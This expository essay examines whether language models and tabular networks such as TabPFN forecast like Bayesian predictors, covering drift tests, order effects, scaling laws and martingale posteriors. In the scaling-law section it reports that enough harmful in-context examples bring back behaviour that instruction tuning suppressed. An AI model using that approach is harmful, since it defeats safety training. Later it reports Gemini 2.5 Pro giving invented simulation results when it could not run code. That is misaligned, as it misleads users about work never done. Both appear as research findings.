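Even for a perfect forecaster, the first two statistics will differ from zero by chance. Falck and colleagues therefore ran an exact Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior through the same procedure 300 times, and counted a language model as failing if its result fell outside the range that contained 95 per cent of the Bayesian predictor's results. The choice of prior hardly matters here, because 50 tosses outweigh most priors.

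The main test used 50 tosses of a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of heads, followed by 200 simulated runs of 25 or 100 tosses. A second used numbers from a Gaussian with unknown mean and a variance of 1. A third used a list of patients in which 70 per cent of those with fever and 30 per cent of those without had a disease. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results describe language models up to 2023.

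### What those models did

Most models passed the tests on runs of 25 coin tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common on runs of 100. When Falck and colleagues had the two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, simulate 1,000 tosses after seeing 100, the simulated tosses drifted steadily towards heads.

The Gaussian results were worse. With a true mean of −1 and 100 observations, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on runs of 50. But GPT-3.5's simulated numbers had a variance of 0.71, when the prompt specified 1. No prior over the mean could produce this, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the stated variance, so a Bayesian forecast would have a variance above 1. With a true mean of 0, models often seemed to pass on short runs. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

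For a fair coin, the spread of Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's estimates shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as data accumulated. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain this. GPT-3.5's spread was too small after a few tosses, which would require a prior concentrated near the true value. But that prior would also have kept the spread small after many tosses, when it was too large.

The passes on short runs are weak evidence, because the halfway rule, which no prior produces, would usually pass the short test and fail the long one. After 35 heads in 50 tosses, the rule's drift statistic over runs of 25 tosses would be about 0.009, well within the 0.025 or so that the reference Bayesian's can differ from zero by chance. Over runs of 100 tosses, the rule's drift would be about 0.019, which exceeds the chance range of about 0.013.

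### Is the test fair?

Falck and colleagues' prompts stated that the tosses were independent and identically distributed, so a Bayesian who believed the prompt would have passed their test. But a prompt is only text, and the order matters in most text, so a model might still give some probability to other explanations, such as that somebody made up the list. In Xie and colleagues' account, even a model that did perfect Bayesian inference over documents could fail the test for this kind of reason.

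That defence makes the claim much less interesting. Every one-step forecaster is coherent in the broad sense of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, so no experiment could show that a language model isn't. The company with the drug trial needs a prior over the drug's effect.

Small errors also compound. If each simulated step has a 1 per cent chance of an error, 22 per cent of 25-step runs contain at least one, as do 63 per cent of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, which is why they kept most runs short and removed runs with extreme averages. However, errors in random directions would mostly cancel in the drift statistic, so a consistent drift points to a bias. Whatever their cause, the errors are a problem for users who need long simulations.

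The most basic objection concerns *position encoding*, the information language models add to their input about each token's place in the text. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on coin tosses with and without position encoding. Reordering the tosses had a small but real effect on the forecasts with any of four standard encodings, but changed them by no more than rounding error without one.

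They then changed the position numbers in a trained language model, Qwen2.5 7B, to restart at every example. This reduced the variance in its predictions due to the order of the examples by a factor of 21. But on a task in which the first example had a special role, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A language model needs to use order for most of the tasks people give it, so it can't be expected to ignore order completely when a prompt contains exchangeable data.

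The size of the violation therefore matters, and Falck and colleagues derive a rough limit on it. A Bayesian's remaining variance about the coin shrinks like 1/n, so one can estimate that variance from the simulations only if violations are much smaller than 1/n.

### Bayesian on average over orders

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail these tests, but argue that the failures should be priced in log loss instead of counted as refutations. For data without a natural order, they split a model's excess loss over the Bayesian forecast b into two parts:

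average over orders of KL(b ‖ q) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

Here q is the model's forecast for one order of the context, q̄ is its average forecast over all orders, and J, which is never negative, is the extra loss from using a single order.

Suppose a model has seen seven heads in ten tosses, and gives the next head a probability of 7/12 when the tosses come in one order and 9/12 when they come in another. The average forecast q̄ is 8/12, which is exactly Laplace's forecast b, so KL(b ‖ q̄) is zero and the model is Bayesian in expectation. It is not Bayesian in realization, because a user who tries only one order gets a wrong forecast whichever order it is. If q is the forecast for a single order, KL(b ‖ q) averages 0.023 bits over the two orders.

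Real language models show a similar pattern. After 256 tosses, the forecasts of Qwen2.5 7B were 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian ones, and those of the 14B version were 0.011 bits worse. Averaging each model's forecasts over different orders of the tosses brought them within about 0.002 and 0.001 bits of the Bayesian ones, on a slightly different measure. Most of the error in these experiments therefore came from the models' sensitivity to the order of the tosses.

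With 256 tosses, this test can barely distinguish a Bayesian from someone who forecasts with the raw frequency. After 179 heads, the two differ by about 0.000002 bits, far less than the model's own error. Chlon and colleagues recognise this and also compare the rules on short contexts. With four possible symbols and four observations, the order-averaged forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies. But the raw frequency gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared, so almost any cautious rule would pass this test. For a coin, the halfway rule is also closer than the raw frequency to their Bayesian reference after three or four heads in four tosses.

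Averaging forecasts over the possible orders of past data removes contradictions caused by order, but it doesn't guarantee that forecasts after different amounts of data are consistent with each other. The halfway rule, for example, already ignores the order of past tosses, so averaging leaves it unchanged, yet no prior produces it.

Small losses per forecast can also add up. A loss of 0.020 bits per toss becomes 2 bits over 100 tosses, so the model typically gives the whole sequence about a quarter of the probability that a Bayesian would. Someone who wants one forecast from one prompt can ignore this loss, but it matters to the company simulating half a drug trial.

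On ordinary tasks, the benefit of averaging a model's forecasts over different prompt orders varies a lot. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, each with eight worked examples in 16 different orders. Averaging the forecasts lowered the log loss by only 0.002 nats and didn't measurably change the accuracy. When the prompt contained pieces of evidence for answering factual questions, averaging over their order gained 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. Shuffling material that has no inherent order and averaging the forecasts is a simple precaution for a user who can run the model several times.

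### Learning curves with a Bayesian shape

Another way to look for Bayesian behaviour is to ask how quickly a model improves as a prompt gets longer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the hidden-concept account into a formula. With one right concept and one alternative, the probability of the correct answer after n examples is

(ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

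The ρ's are the prior probabilities of the two concepts, the P's are the probabilities that the concepts give to each correct answer, and K is the number of updates each example counts for, which can be more or less than one. The formula assumes that all examples are equally informative. With the earlier numbers and K = 1, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.31 with no examples to 0.73 after five and 0.90 after ten.

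Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to small networks trained on synthetic documents like those of Xie and colleagues. Given the first 5 per cent of each learning curve, it predicted the rest with a relative error of 0.049, against 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. On seven real models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. All four formulas they tried had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and the logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian formula. They conclude that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how the models behave, but say they haven't proved it.

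The fitted numbers can still be useful. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after *instruction tuning*, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but a prompt with enough harmful examples still brought the behaviour back. The formula explains why, since in the example above, cutting the prior from 1 to 0.01 per cent only raises the number of examples needed for even odds from about four to about eight.

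A learning curve averages over many prompts, so it says nothing about whether one model's forecasts contradict each other.

### Newer models, with and without reasoning

Results from coin-flip experiments still conflict. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly update as a Bayesian would, and that most deviations come from a poor prior. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses, one per turn of a conversation, and compared their predictions with Laplace's rule. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while those of larger models frequently moved almost to 0 or 1.

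A biased prior can't easily explain that overconfidence. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, a forecast near 1 for heads would require a prior that almost rules out coins like the one being tossed. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it was worded as a request to predict the next flip. The best single guess for such a coin is always heads, so the model's probabilities may reflect that choice more than an estimate of the coin's bias.

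All these tests read off a forecast directly, but many newer models can write out their reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built a game in which a model has to identify one of eight invented protein classes from experiments. The prompt states the prior and the probability of every result, so the model's answers can be compared with an exact posterior. All five models tested were far off without reasoning, but the three that supported reasoning came close to the exact answer when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B then identified proteins as well as an exact Bayesian did.

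In a harder version, the probabilities involved integrals with no closed form. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported invented results. Once it could run Python, its error fell nearly to zero.

This is a different ability from the one Falck and colleagues tested. The model's answers are consistent with one prior because the user supplied the prior and the model did the calculation. Its unaided forecasts need not come from any prior, and Filbry and colleagues' check on questions about future events suggests that they don't. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, the probabilities contradicted each other in more than half of the cases for nearly every model and type of contradiction. Within one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, Gemma 4 31B contradicted itself in one case out of 30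 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about three out of 30. A user who needs consistent probabilities should therefore ask for them in the same conversation.

### Training for better updating

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the drift test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question over and over, with all earlier answers in context. The average forecast drifted for about five answers and then settled.

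Forecasts can settle without being coherent, as the halfway rule's do. Here they could also end up worse than they started. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 78 per cent when it was asked once to 50 per cent when it answered repeatedly. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt first restored accuracy to 78 per cent and reduced the drift.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models so that their early forecasts matched their later ones, which cut the drift substantially. The effect on calibration was mixed. With five starting answers, the average gap between Llama's stated confidence and its accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 0.107 to 0.067. On a set of science questions, the tuned model with one starting answer had a larger gap (0.194) than the original (0.125).

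A more direct approach is to train a language model on a Bayesian's answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer over five rounds. They compared one version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant with another trained on the flights users chose. The version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on users' choices did so 69 per cent of the time. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is near chance.

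The ideal result of training on real outcomes with log loss is already the Bayesian forecast, but real choices are a noisy signal in the early rounds, when even the best recommendation is often wrong. The Bayesian assistant's picks remove that noise, and they are also exactly what the test measures. The model trained on them still learned more than the assistant's top pick. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the last choice only 17 per cent.

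Tsvilodub and colleagues also shuffled the earlier rounds and found no significant change in how often either trained model agreed with the Bayesian. They take this as evidence that order doesn't affect the models' recommendations. But the overall rate could stay the same even if shuffling changed the recommendations for individual users. Comparing each user's recommendations before and after shuffling would show whether it did.

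## Recovering a posterior distribution from predictions

Two forecasters may both give heads a probability of 2/3, one after studying the coin for years and the other after seeing only ten tosses. More tosses would teach the second forecaster a lot and the first almost nothing, but this difference doesn't appear in their forecasts. Many users therefore need more from a network than a forecast for the next outcome. *TabCUQ* (2026) notes, for example, that a positive estimate of an average doesn't establish that the true average is positive. To judge whether it is, the user needs a posterior distribution over the average.

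### Separating noise from ignorance

Statisticians call the randomness that would remain with unlimited data *aleatoric* uncertainty, and the uncertainty that more data would remove *epistemic* uncertainty. "Noise" and "ignorance" are shorter names for them. If r is the coin's unknown probability of heads, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is the sum of the two:

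Var(next toss) = E[r(1 − r)] + Var(r)

After seven heads in ten coin tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior on the probability of heads assigns the next toss a variance of 0.222. Of this, 0.205 comes from the randomness of the toss and 0.017 from uncertainty about the probability of heads. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the total variance is 0.210, but only 0.0002 of it comes from uncertainty about that probability.

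Falck and colleagues point out that a single forecast can't reveal this split, but forecasts for several outcomes can. If the forecasts are exchangeable, the probability of two heads in a row is the average of r², so

Var(r) = P(two heads) − P(heads)²

For the Bayesian above, this is 8/12 × 9/13 − (8/12)², or 0.017. It would be zero for a forecaster who was certain that r is 2/3. For a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation needs only two runs of a network, one with the original context and one with a head added.

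Separating noise from the uncertainty that more data could reduce matters when choosing what to measure next. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that existing methods for choosing experiments with TabPFN use the total variance. These methods can waste measurements on settings where the variance is high only because of noise.

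### Simulating the missing data

The variance of r is only one feature of a posterior. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, showed how to get the whole distribution from a predictor. They start from the idea that we are uncertain about a quantity because we haven't seen all the data. Anyone who had seen the entire population could simply compute it. So they let the predictor fill in the rest of the population:

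1. Start from the n real observations.
2. Draw an outcome from the predictor's forecast, add it to the data and update the forecast. Repeat until the data set is very long.
3. Compute the quantity of interest on the completed data set, real observations included.
4. Go back to the original n observations and repeat the whole simulation many times.

The values from step 3 vary from run to run, and their distribution is the *martingale posterior*. The quantity can be a median, a regression slope or anything else computable from a complete data set, and it needn't be a parameter of any model. If the population is finite, as in a drug trial with 50 patients still to come, the simulation can stop at the last patient.

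Updating the forecast after every draw is essential. The ordinary bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty, instead draws a new data set of size n from a forecast that never changes.

For a coin, the argument that each simulation settles on a value runs as follows. Write pₙ for the forecast after n tosses.

1. By the martingale property, each change in the forecast averages zero given everything before it. Changes at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of a later forecast p_N is the sum of the expected squared changes up to then.
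2. Forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so that variance can't exceed pₙ(1 − pₙ), however long the simulation runs. The squared changes therefore have a finite total, and the later ones must become negligible.
3. Doob's convergence theorem strengthens this. With probability one, the forecast in each run approaches a limit, and the frequency of heads approaches the same limit.
4. Averaged over runs, the limit equals the forecast pₙ that the simulation started from. Simulating reveals how uncertain the predictor is without shifting its estimate.

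With Laplace's rule, the limits follow the usual posterior exactly. By de Finetti's theorem, the rule gives any particular sequence of future tosses with k heads and m − k tails the probability

∫ rᵏ (1 − r)ᵐ⁻ᵏ p(r | data) dr

This is also the probability of getting that sequence by drawing r from the posterior and then tossing a coin that lands heads with probability r. The long-run frequency of heads in such a sequence is r. So after seven heads in ten tosses, the long-run frequencies in the simulated sequences follow the Beta(8, 4) distribution, with density 1,320 r⁷(1 − r)³, although no step of the simulation used a prior or Bayes' rule.

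Fong and colleagues illustrate the same result with ten numbers from a Gaussian with unknown mean. After 1,000 simulated observations per run, the distribution of the estimates was very close to the exact posterior.

The method also works on a small trained network. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer on tosses of coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform prior. Simulations from an empty context approximately recovered this prior, and simulations after 5 heads in 32 tosses closely matched the correct Beta(6, 28) posterior. The results were less clear for a transformer trained on eight linear regression tasks. Given data from outside those tasks, its simulated posterior matched neither the posterior for the eight tasks nor the one for the full range of tasks. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network itself departs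 from both or the simulation is invalid for such data.

### TabPFN drifts

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer tested whether TabPFN has the martingale property. They gave it 25 numbers from a skewed distribution and let it simulate up to 1,000 more, adding each one to its context. If TabPFN had the property, the average forecast would have stayed the same. Instead, it first became wider and then clearly more skewed. The test used one small data set and an early version of TabPFN, but the change was obvious in a plot.

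Nagler and Rügamer concluded that simulating with TabPFN itself would give meaningless results. They use it only for the initial forecast at the input of interest, and then continue with a simple formula. If P(y) is the current probability of an outcome no greater than y, then after each simulated outcome y′ the new probability is

(1 − α) P(y) + α H(P(y), P(y′))

The function H describes a smooth bump of probability around y′, and the weight α shrinks as the data grow. The formula has the martingale property exactly, so the average new forecast equals the old one. This holds because y′ is drawn from the forecast, which makes P(y′) equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and H is built so that its average over that range is P(y).

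This is also much faster, because TabPFN runs only once on the observed data. On eight public data sets, intervals meant to contain the 90 per cent quantile nine times out of ten did so 79 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 57 to 90 per cent for the ordinary bootstrap. The true quantiles are unknown for real data, so Nagler and Rügamer instead used the predictions of another TabPFN, fitted to the held-out 80 per cent of each data set. The test therefore can't detect errors that TabPFN makes on both parts of the data.

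The drawback is that the formula, rather than TabPFN, determines how quickly the forecast responds to new data. That response measures ignorance, so the resulting posterior describes a hybrid of the formula and TabPFN.

### Keeping the network throughout

In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues take the opposite approach and let TabPFN make every forecast. They accept that foundation models can violate the martingale property, and cite Ye and Namkoong's *Exchangeable sequence models quantify uncertainty over latent concepts* (2024) among the studies that show this. But they argue that the property is sufficient but not necessary for a simulation to converge.

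TabPFN predicts outcomes but not inputs, so each simulated row takes two draws:

1. Copy the inputs of a randomly chosen row, real or simulated.
2. Draw an outcome for those inputs from TabPFN's forecast, and add the new row to the table.
3. After 500 new rows, in most cases, fit the quantity of interest to the completed table.
4. Repeat from the original table to get 100 values.

The quantities of interest were the coefficients of a linear regression when the outcome was numerical, and of a logistic regression when it was a class. These coefficients have a definite value in any population, even if the real relationship isn't linear.

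The martingale property isn't necessary for recovering a posterior distribution. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) introduces a weaker condition, which allows predictions to drift as long as the sizes of all future drifts have a finite sum. When Ng and colleagues checked TabPFN against this condition on a small classification problem, the sum was still growing after 1,000 simulated rows. By then the individual drifts were too small to distinguish from numerical error, so the check was inconclusive.

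However, a simulation can converge to the wrong answer. The halfway rule satisfies the weaker condition, but its simulations always end at 0.5, so after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses its martingale posterior would put all its probability on the coin being fair. Whether TabPFN's drift causes a similar error has to be tested empirically.

### Thirty tests and a weak baseline

Ng and colleagues tested the method on 11 synthetic and 19 real problems, drawing 100 data sets of 20 to 200 rows for each problem. They used each data set to compute a region that should contain all the true coefficients at once with 95 per cent probability, and counted how often it did. For the real problems, they treated the coefficients fitted to the full data set as the true ones.

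The regions reached the 95 per cent target on 22 of the 30 problems. On the 16 linear regression problems, coverage was never below 90 per cent. Classification was less reliable, with coverage of 78 to 91 per cent on the four synthetic problems. Many of the other results were at or near 100 per cent, which means the regions were larger than necessary.

The most striking comparison is on a wine dataset, where TabMGP covered the truth 93 per cent of the time and the Bayesian baseline only 9 per cent. According to an appendix, the baseline's prior was a Gaussian centred on the coefficients that best fit the data, with a spread also calculated from the data. The Bayesian update then used the same data again.

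Counting the evidence twice roughly halves the posterior variance. The wine problem has 40 coefficients, and by the usual large-sample approximation, a 95 per cent region for them would contain the truth only about 7 per cent of the time if its variances were half what they should be. So double counting alone could explain the baseline's 9 per cent coverage.

Another appendix reports a more conventional baseline, which gives each coefficient a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The table shows each method's coverage, with the typical sum of the coefficients' posterior variances in brackets.

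| Problem | TabMGP | Bayes, prior built from the data | Bayes, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.93 (11.0) | 0.09 (12.5) | 0.98 (33.1) |
| Yeast | 0.97 (11.1) | 0.33 (10.8) | 1.00 (26.9) |
| Abalone | 0.97 (0.95) | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.98 (1.62) |
| Concrete | 0.91 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.10) |
| Synthetic classes, worst case | 0.78 (0.88) | 0.52 (0.57) | 1.00 (1.37) |

With the wide prior, coverage was at least 96 per cent on every problem. Ng and colleagues left this baseline out of their main comparison because its regions were so wide. Wide regions are a real disadvantage, but the baseline they kept makes Bayesian inference look far less reliable than it is.

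TabMGP usually gives narrower posteriors than Bayesian inference with a vague prior, but they may be overconfident. On the wine data, it had a third of the variance and nearly the intended coverage. TabPFN presumably gains this precision from what it learned in training. A carefully chosen prior might make Bayesian inference as precise, but neither baseline uses one.

TabMGP is also slow. Computing each of the 100 values took about 70 seconds for classification and 200 for regression, although these computations can run in parallel. The Bayesian baseline took less than a minute in total.

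### When to stop simulating

Ng and colleagues decide when to stop simulating by tracking the distance between the coefficients fitted to the completed table and those fitted to the real data, averaged over coefficients and runs. They treat the simulation as long enough once this distance levels off above zero. This happened within 500 rows for most problems and within about 1,000 for the slower ones, including wine and yeast.

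A distance that keeps growing or suddenly spikes during a run is a sign that the posterior may not exist. Most spikes came from data sets with too little variety, where TabPFN's simulated rows made the regression unstable. Coverage can also be too low in classification problems with few rows per coefficient.

This check can miss two problems, one of which is drift. After 35 heads in 50 tosses, the halfway rule's average frequency falls from 0.70 to 0.56 over 500 simulated tosses and eventually reaches 0.5. The rule still passes because the distance from the starting value levels off at 0.2. Also plotting the average estimate, which should stay close to its starting value, would show the drift.

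The other mistake is to stop the simulation too early when there are many real observations. Under Laplace's rule, with n real tosses, the variance of the forecasts after m simulated tosses is a fraction m/(m + n + 2) of the full posterior variance. With 500 simulated tosses, that is 98 per cent for 10 real tosses, 71 per cent for 200 and only 33 per cent for 1,000. The spread can also seem to level off too soon. With 200 real tosses, going from 750 to 1,000 simulated ones raises the standard deviation by less than 3 per cent, but a sixth of the variance is still missing. A simulation several times as long as the real data set is therefore safer.

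### Using past forecasts instead of simulated ones

Fortini and colleagues avoid simulation altogether. They measure ignorance by how much the forecasts moved as the real data came in. If gₖ is the forecast for heads after k tosses, their estimate is

Var(r) ≈ (1/n²) Σ k² (gₖ − gₖ₋₁)²

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n. Each new toss moves a good forecast by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k, and the factor k² corrects for this. Under suitable conditions, the posterior for r is then approximately a Gaussian centred on the current forecast with this variance. Fortini and colleagues call this result a predictive central limit theorem, and prove a version for outcomes that depend on inputs.

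The approximation is accurate only with a fair amount of data. For ten tosses that all land heads except the third, sixth and ninth, the formula with Laplace's rule gives a variance of 0.0125, while the exact posterior variance is 0.0171. With 1,000 tosses, both are about 0.0002.

The conditions allow some drift, but the remaining drift must shrink faster than 1/√n, which rules out the halfway rule. A small transformer trained on coin flips appeared to satisfy the conditions. Fortini and colleagues did not test TabPFN, because simulation noise had obscured the signal in their earlier attempt to check stricter conditions. They therefore assume that the theorem applies to TabPFN.

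To use the method on a table, they shuffle the rows, run TabPFN on the first row, then the first two rows and so on, and record how its forecast changes. They tested the method on three synthetic problems with ten inputs, using 50 data sets for each. The 95 per cent intervals at single inputs covered the truth 87 to 97 per cent of the time with 200 rows, and at least 98 per cent of the time with 1,000. Bands meant to cover the truth at several points at once did worse on small tables. On count data, their coverage was 48 per cent with 200 rows and 96 per cent with 1,000.

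On the count data, the intervals from Nagler and Rügamer's method covered the truth only 7 per cent of the time with 1,000 rows. However, their convergence proof assumes a continuous outcome, so it does not apply to counts. On the other two problems, their intervals covered the truth almost always but were about twice as wide as those of Fortini and colleagues.

The new method can also misclassify ignorance as noise. In two classification examples, TabPFN gave all classes similar probabilities at inputs far from any data. Its forecasts there hardly changed as it received more rows, so the formula gave a low value for ignorance. A user would wrongly conclude that collecting data in that region wouldn't help. Fortini and colleagues suggest this could help someone who wants to keep a search close to known cases, such as molecules known to be safe.

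### A posterior with no prior behind it

*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls the martingale posterior "prior-free" only in the sense that nobody specifies a prior for the parameter. An exchangeable forecaster still has an implicit prior, and its martingale posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior under that prior.

Forecasting each toss with the raw frequency of heads so far is a borderline case. After seven heads in ten tosses, simulating future tosses this way gives a Beta(7, 3) distribution for r, the coin's probability of heads, which looks like a reasonable posterior. Bayes' rule would give the same distribution from a "prior" density proportional to 1/(r(1 − r)), but the area under that curve is infinite, so it isn't a proper prior. After ten heads in ten tosses, every simulated toss lands heads, so the posterior puts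 all its probability on r = 1.

If the forecasts have the martingale property but aren't exchangeable, the posterior still describes where the forecaster expects its own predictions to end up, and its average equals the current forecast. The forecasts are coherent in this sense, but the forecaster may still use the data badly. For example, under the rule where the first toss fixes every later forecast, the posterior puts all its probability on r = 0.7 after a first head, even if the next thousand tosses all land tails.

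TabPFN appears to lack even the martingale property, so a posterior simulated from it can't be interpreted through Bayes' rule. The case for trusting it rests on coverage tests like those in *TabMGP*, which measure how often regions built from the posterior contain the true values over many data sets from similar problems. Good coverage doesn't imply that, given one particular table, the coefficients lie in the region with 95 per cent probability.

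## When the data do not fit the training prior

Forecasts can go wrong in two ways when real data are unlike the training tasks. The prior may be wrong for the data, in which case even exact Bayesian forecasts are poor, though they still follow a known rule. The network may also stop approximating Bayesian prediction, because it was never trained on similar context sets.

### A jump in a world of smooth curves

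Suppose someone uses a Gaussian process with kernel exp(−(t − t′)²), whose curves are all very smooth, to predict the brightness of a lamp. The brightness is 0 at time 0 and 1 at time 0.1, because somebody switched the lamp on in between, and it then stays at 1. Exact Bayesian prediction treats the jump as part of a steep slope and forecasts 1.96 at time 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The true brightness, 1, is more than 30 standard deviations below this forecast. The standard deviation depends only on the times of the readings, so surprising values don't increase it.

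The forecast is bad, but anyone can calculate it from the prior. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) states a standard result for predictors of this kind. Under suitable conditions, as data accumulate, the Bayesian's forecasts approach those of whichever model in the prior has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This is why a Bayesian who allowed only an r of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 forecast 0.8 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the coin's true r is 0.7, forecasting 0.8 adds 0.028 nats per toss to the expected log loss, however many tosses follow, but forecasting 0.5 would add 0.082.

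A network trained on the smooth curves may give an entirely different forecast from the exact Bayesian one. Under the prior, two readings 0.1 apart in time differ by 1 or more in about one curve in 700 billion, so the training data will almost certainly not include such a jump. The network could forecast 1.96, 1 or −5 at time 0.2 without any effect on the training loss. Its forecast might even turn out more accurate than the exact Bayesian one by luck.

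The standard result also doesn't apply to a network trained on 50 points and given 5,000. Nagler sees no reason to expect a PFN's predictions at context sizes it wasn't trained on to come from any prior.

Even for an exact Bayesian, the model with the smallest KL divergence may not give the best forecasts, because it has to fit the inputs as well as the outcomes. Kobialka and colleagues proved that when a prior ties the two together, the Bayesian can settle on a poor forecasting rule although the prior contains a better one. In the earlier example of two kinds of clinic, coughing and the virus each affect 80 per cent of patients during an epidemic and 20 per cent otherwise. A real clinic in a dusty town has 80 per cent coughing but only 30 per cent with the virus. Its KL divergence per patient is 0.58 from the epidemic clinic and 0.86 from the other, so the Bayesian becomes certain of an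 epidemic and puts the risk of the virus at 80 per cent, although the other clinic's 20 per cent is much closer. Kobialka and colleagues don't yet know whether the large tabular networks have this problem in practice.

### How the error changes as the context grows

Nagler splits a forecast's error into two parts. The *variance* part is the difference between the forecast and the average forecast over many data sets of the same size. The *bias* part is the difference between that average and the truth.

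Suppose seeds germinate with probability 0.9 at 20 degrees, and the probability falls by 0.03 times the squared distance from 20. A simple predictor forecasts germination at a given temperature by taking the seeds within a fixed number of degrees of it and computing the share that germinated. This number of degrees, the width, is the predictor's only adjustable weight. Suppose training on sets of 50 seeds, spread evenly between 15 and 25 degrees, has set the width to 2 degrees, close to the best value for forecasts at 20 degrees.

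| Seeds in context | Width | Bias at 20 degrees | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 degrees | 0.04 | 0.078 |
| 5,000 | 2 degrees | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 degrees | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Using a hundred times as many seeds removes most of the random error but none of the bias, because the average still includes seeds at 18 and 22 degrees. In the last row, the width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), the best rate for a smooth function of one input, and the total error is about a third of what it is with the fixed width.

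The forecast's variance vanishes if the influence of each data point shrinks fast enough as the number of data points n grows. Nagler proved that if replacing one point changes the forecast by at most L/n^α, for some constant L, the forecast stays within an amount of order n^(1/2 − α) of its average, so any α above 1/2 is enough. In the seed example, α is 1 because each seed's influence is one divided by the number of seeds in the window.

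To remove the bias, a predictor must also eventually depend only on data near the point being predicted. Suppose two varieties of seed respond identically near 20 degrees and differently everywhere else. The right forecast at 20 degrees is the same for both, so a predictor that eventually gets both right must reach that forecast whatever the seeds at 15 or 25 degrees did. Nagler proved that this condition is necessary for any sufficiently rich set of possible truths. If every possible curve were a straight line, distant points would be useful and the argument would fail. The condition isn't sufficient, since a constant forecast doesn't depend on distant points but never improves with more data.

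Transformers satisfy the variance condition automatically. Nagler analysed a network with one attention layer, in which the attention weights add up to 1 and the ratio between any two points' weights is bounded. Each point's influence therefore shrinks as the context grows, whatever parameters the network learns. But the same bound prevents attention from concentrating on nearby points. If a close point gets 20 times the weight of a distant one, and 1 per cent of points are close, the close points get 17 per cent of the total weight, whether the context has a thousand points or a million. Later parts of the network may compensate, but only for context sizes that training covered.

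The first TabPFN, trained on data sets of at most 1,023 rows, behaved much as this analysis predicts. Nagler ran it on 500 simulated data sets with five inputs, where the probability of one class followed a sine wave. The variance of its predictions fell in inverse proportion to the number of rows, while the bias fell until about 1,000 rows and then levelled off. The improvement that users found on larger tables was therefore probably due to falling variance. When Nagler gave the network only the nearest neighbours of each new point, up to 500, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 rows, but the variance was slightly higher.

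### Newer tabular networks

Training now covers much larger tables, but attention still spreads out as contexts grow. *TabICLv2* calls this "attention fading" and says it limits how well networks trained on short contexts handle long ones. One remedy multiplies the scores that determine the attention weights by a learned constant times log n, where n is the number of points in the context. If each of the closest 1 per cent of points has 20 times the weight of each other point when n is 1,000, the ratio rises to 400 when n is a million, and the closest 1 per cent then get 80 per cent of the total weight. Attention can therefore become more local as data accumulate, as Nagler's argument requires.

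Reducing the computation that attention requires could work against this. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) likens standard attention to nearest-neighbour methods because it weighs every pair of rows. Faster designs compress the context into a summary of fixed size, and it is unclear whether any such summary works on new tables. *Chunked TabPFN* (2025) argues against compressing or clustering a long context before TabPFN receives it, because the network then no longer fits a posterior to the data supplied. The same objection applies to the nearest-neighbour fix.

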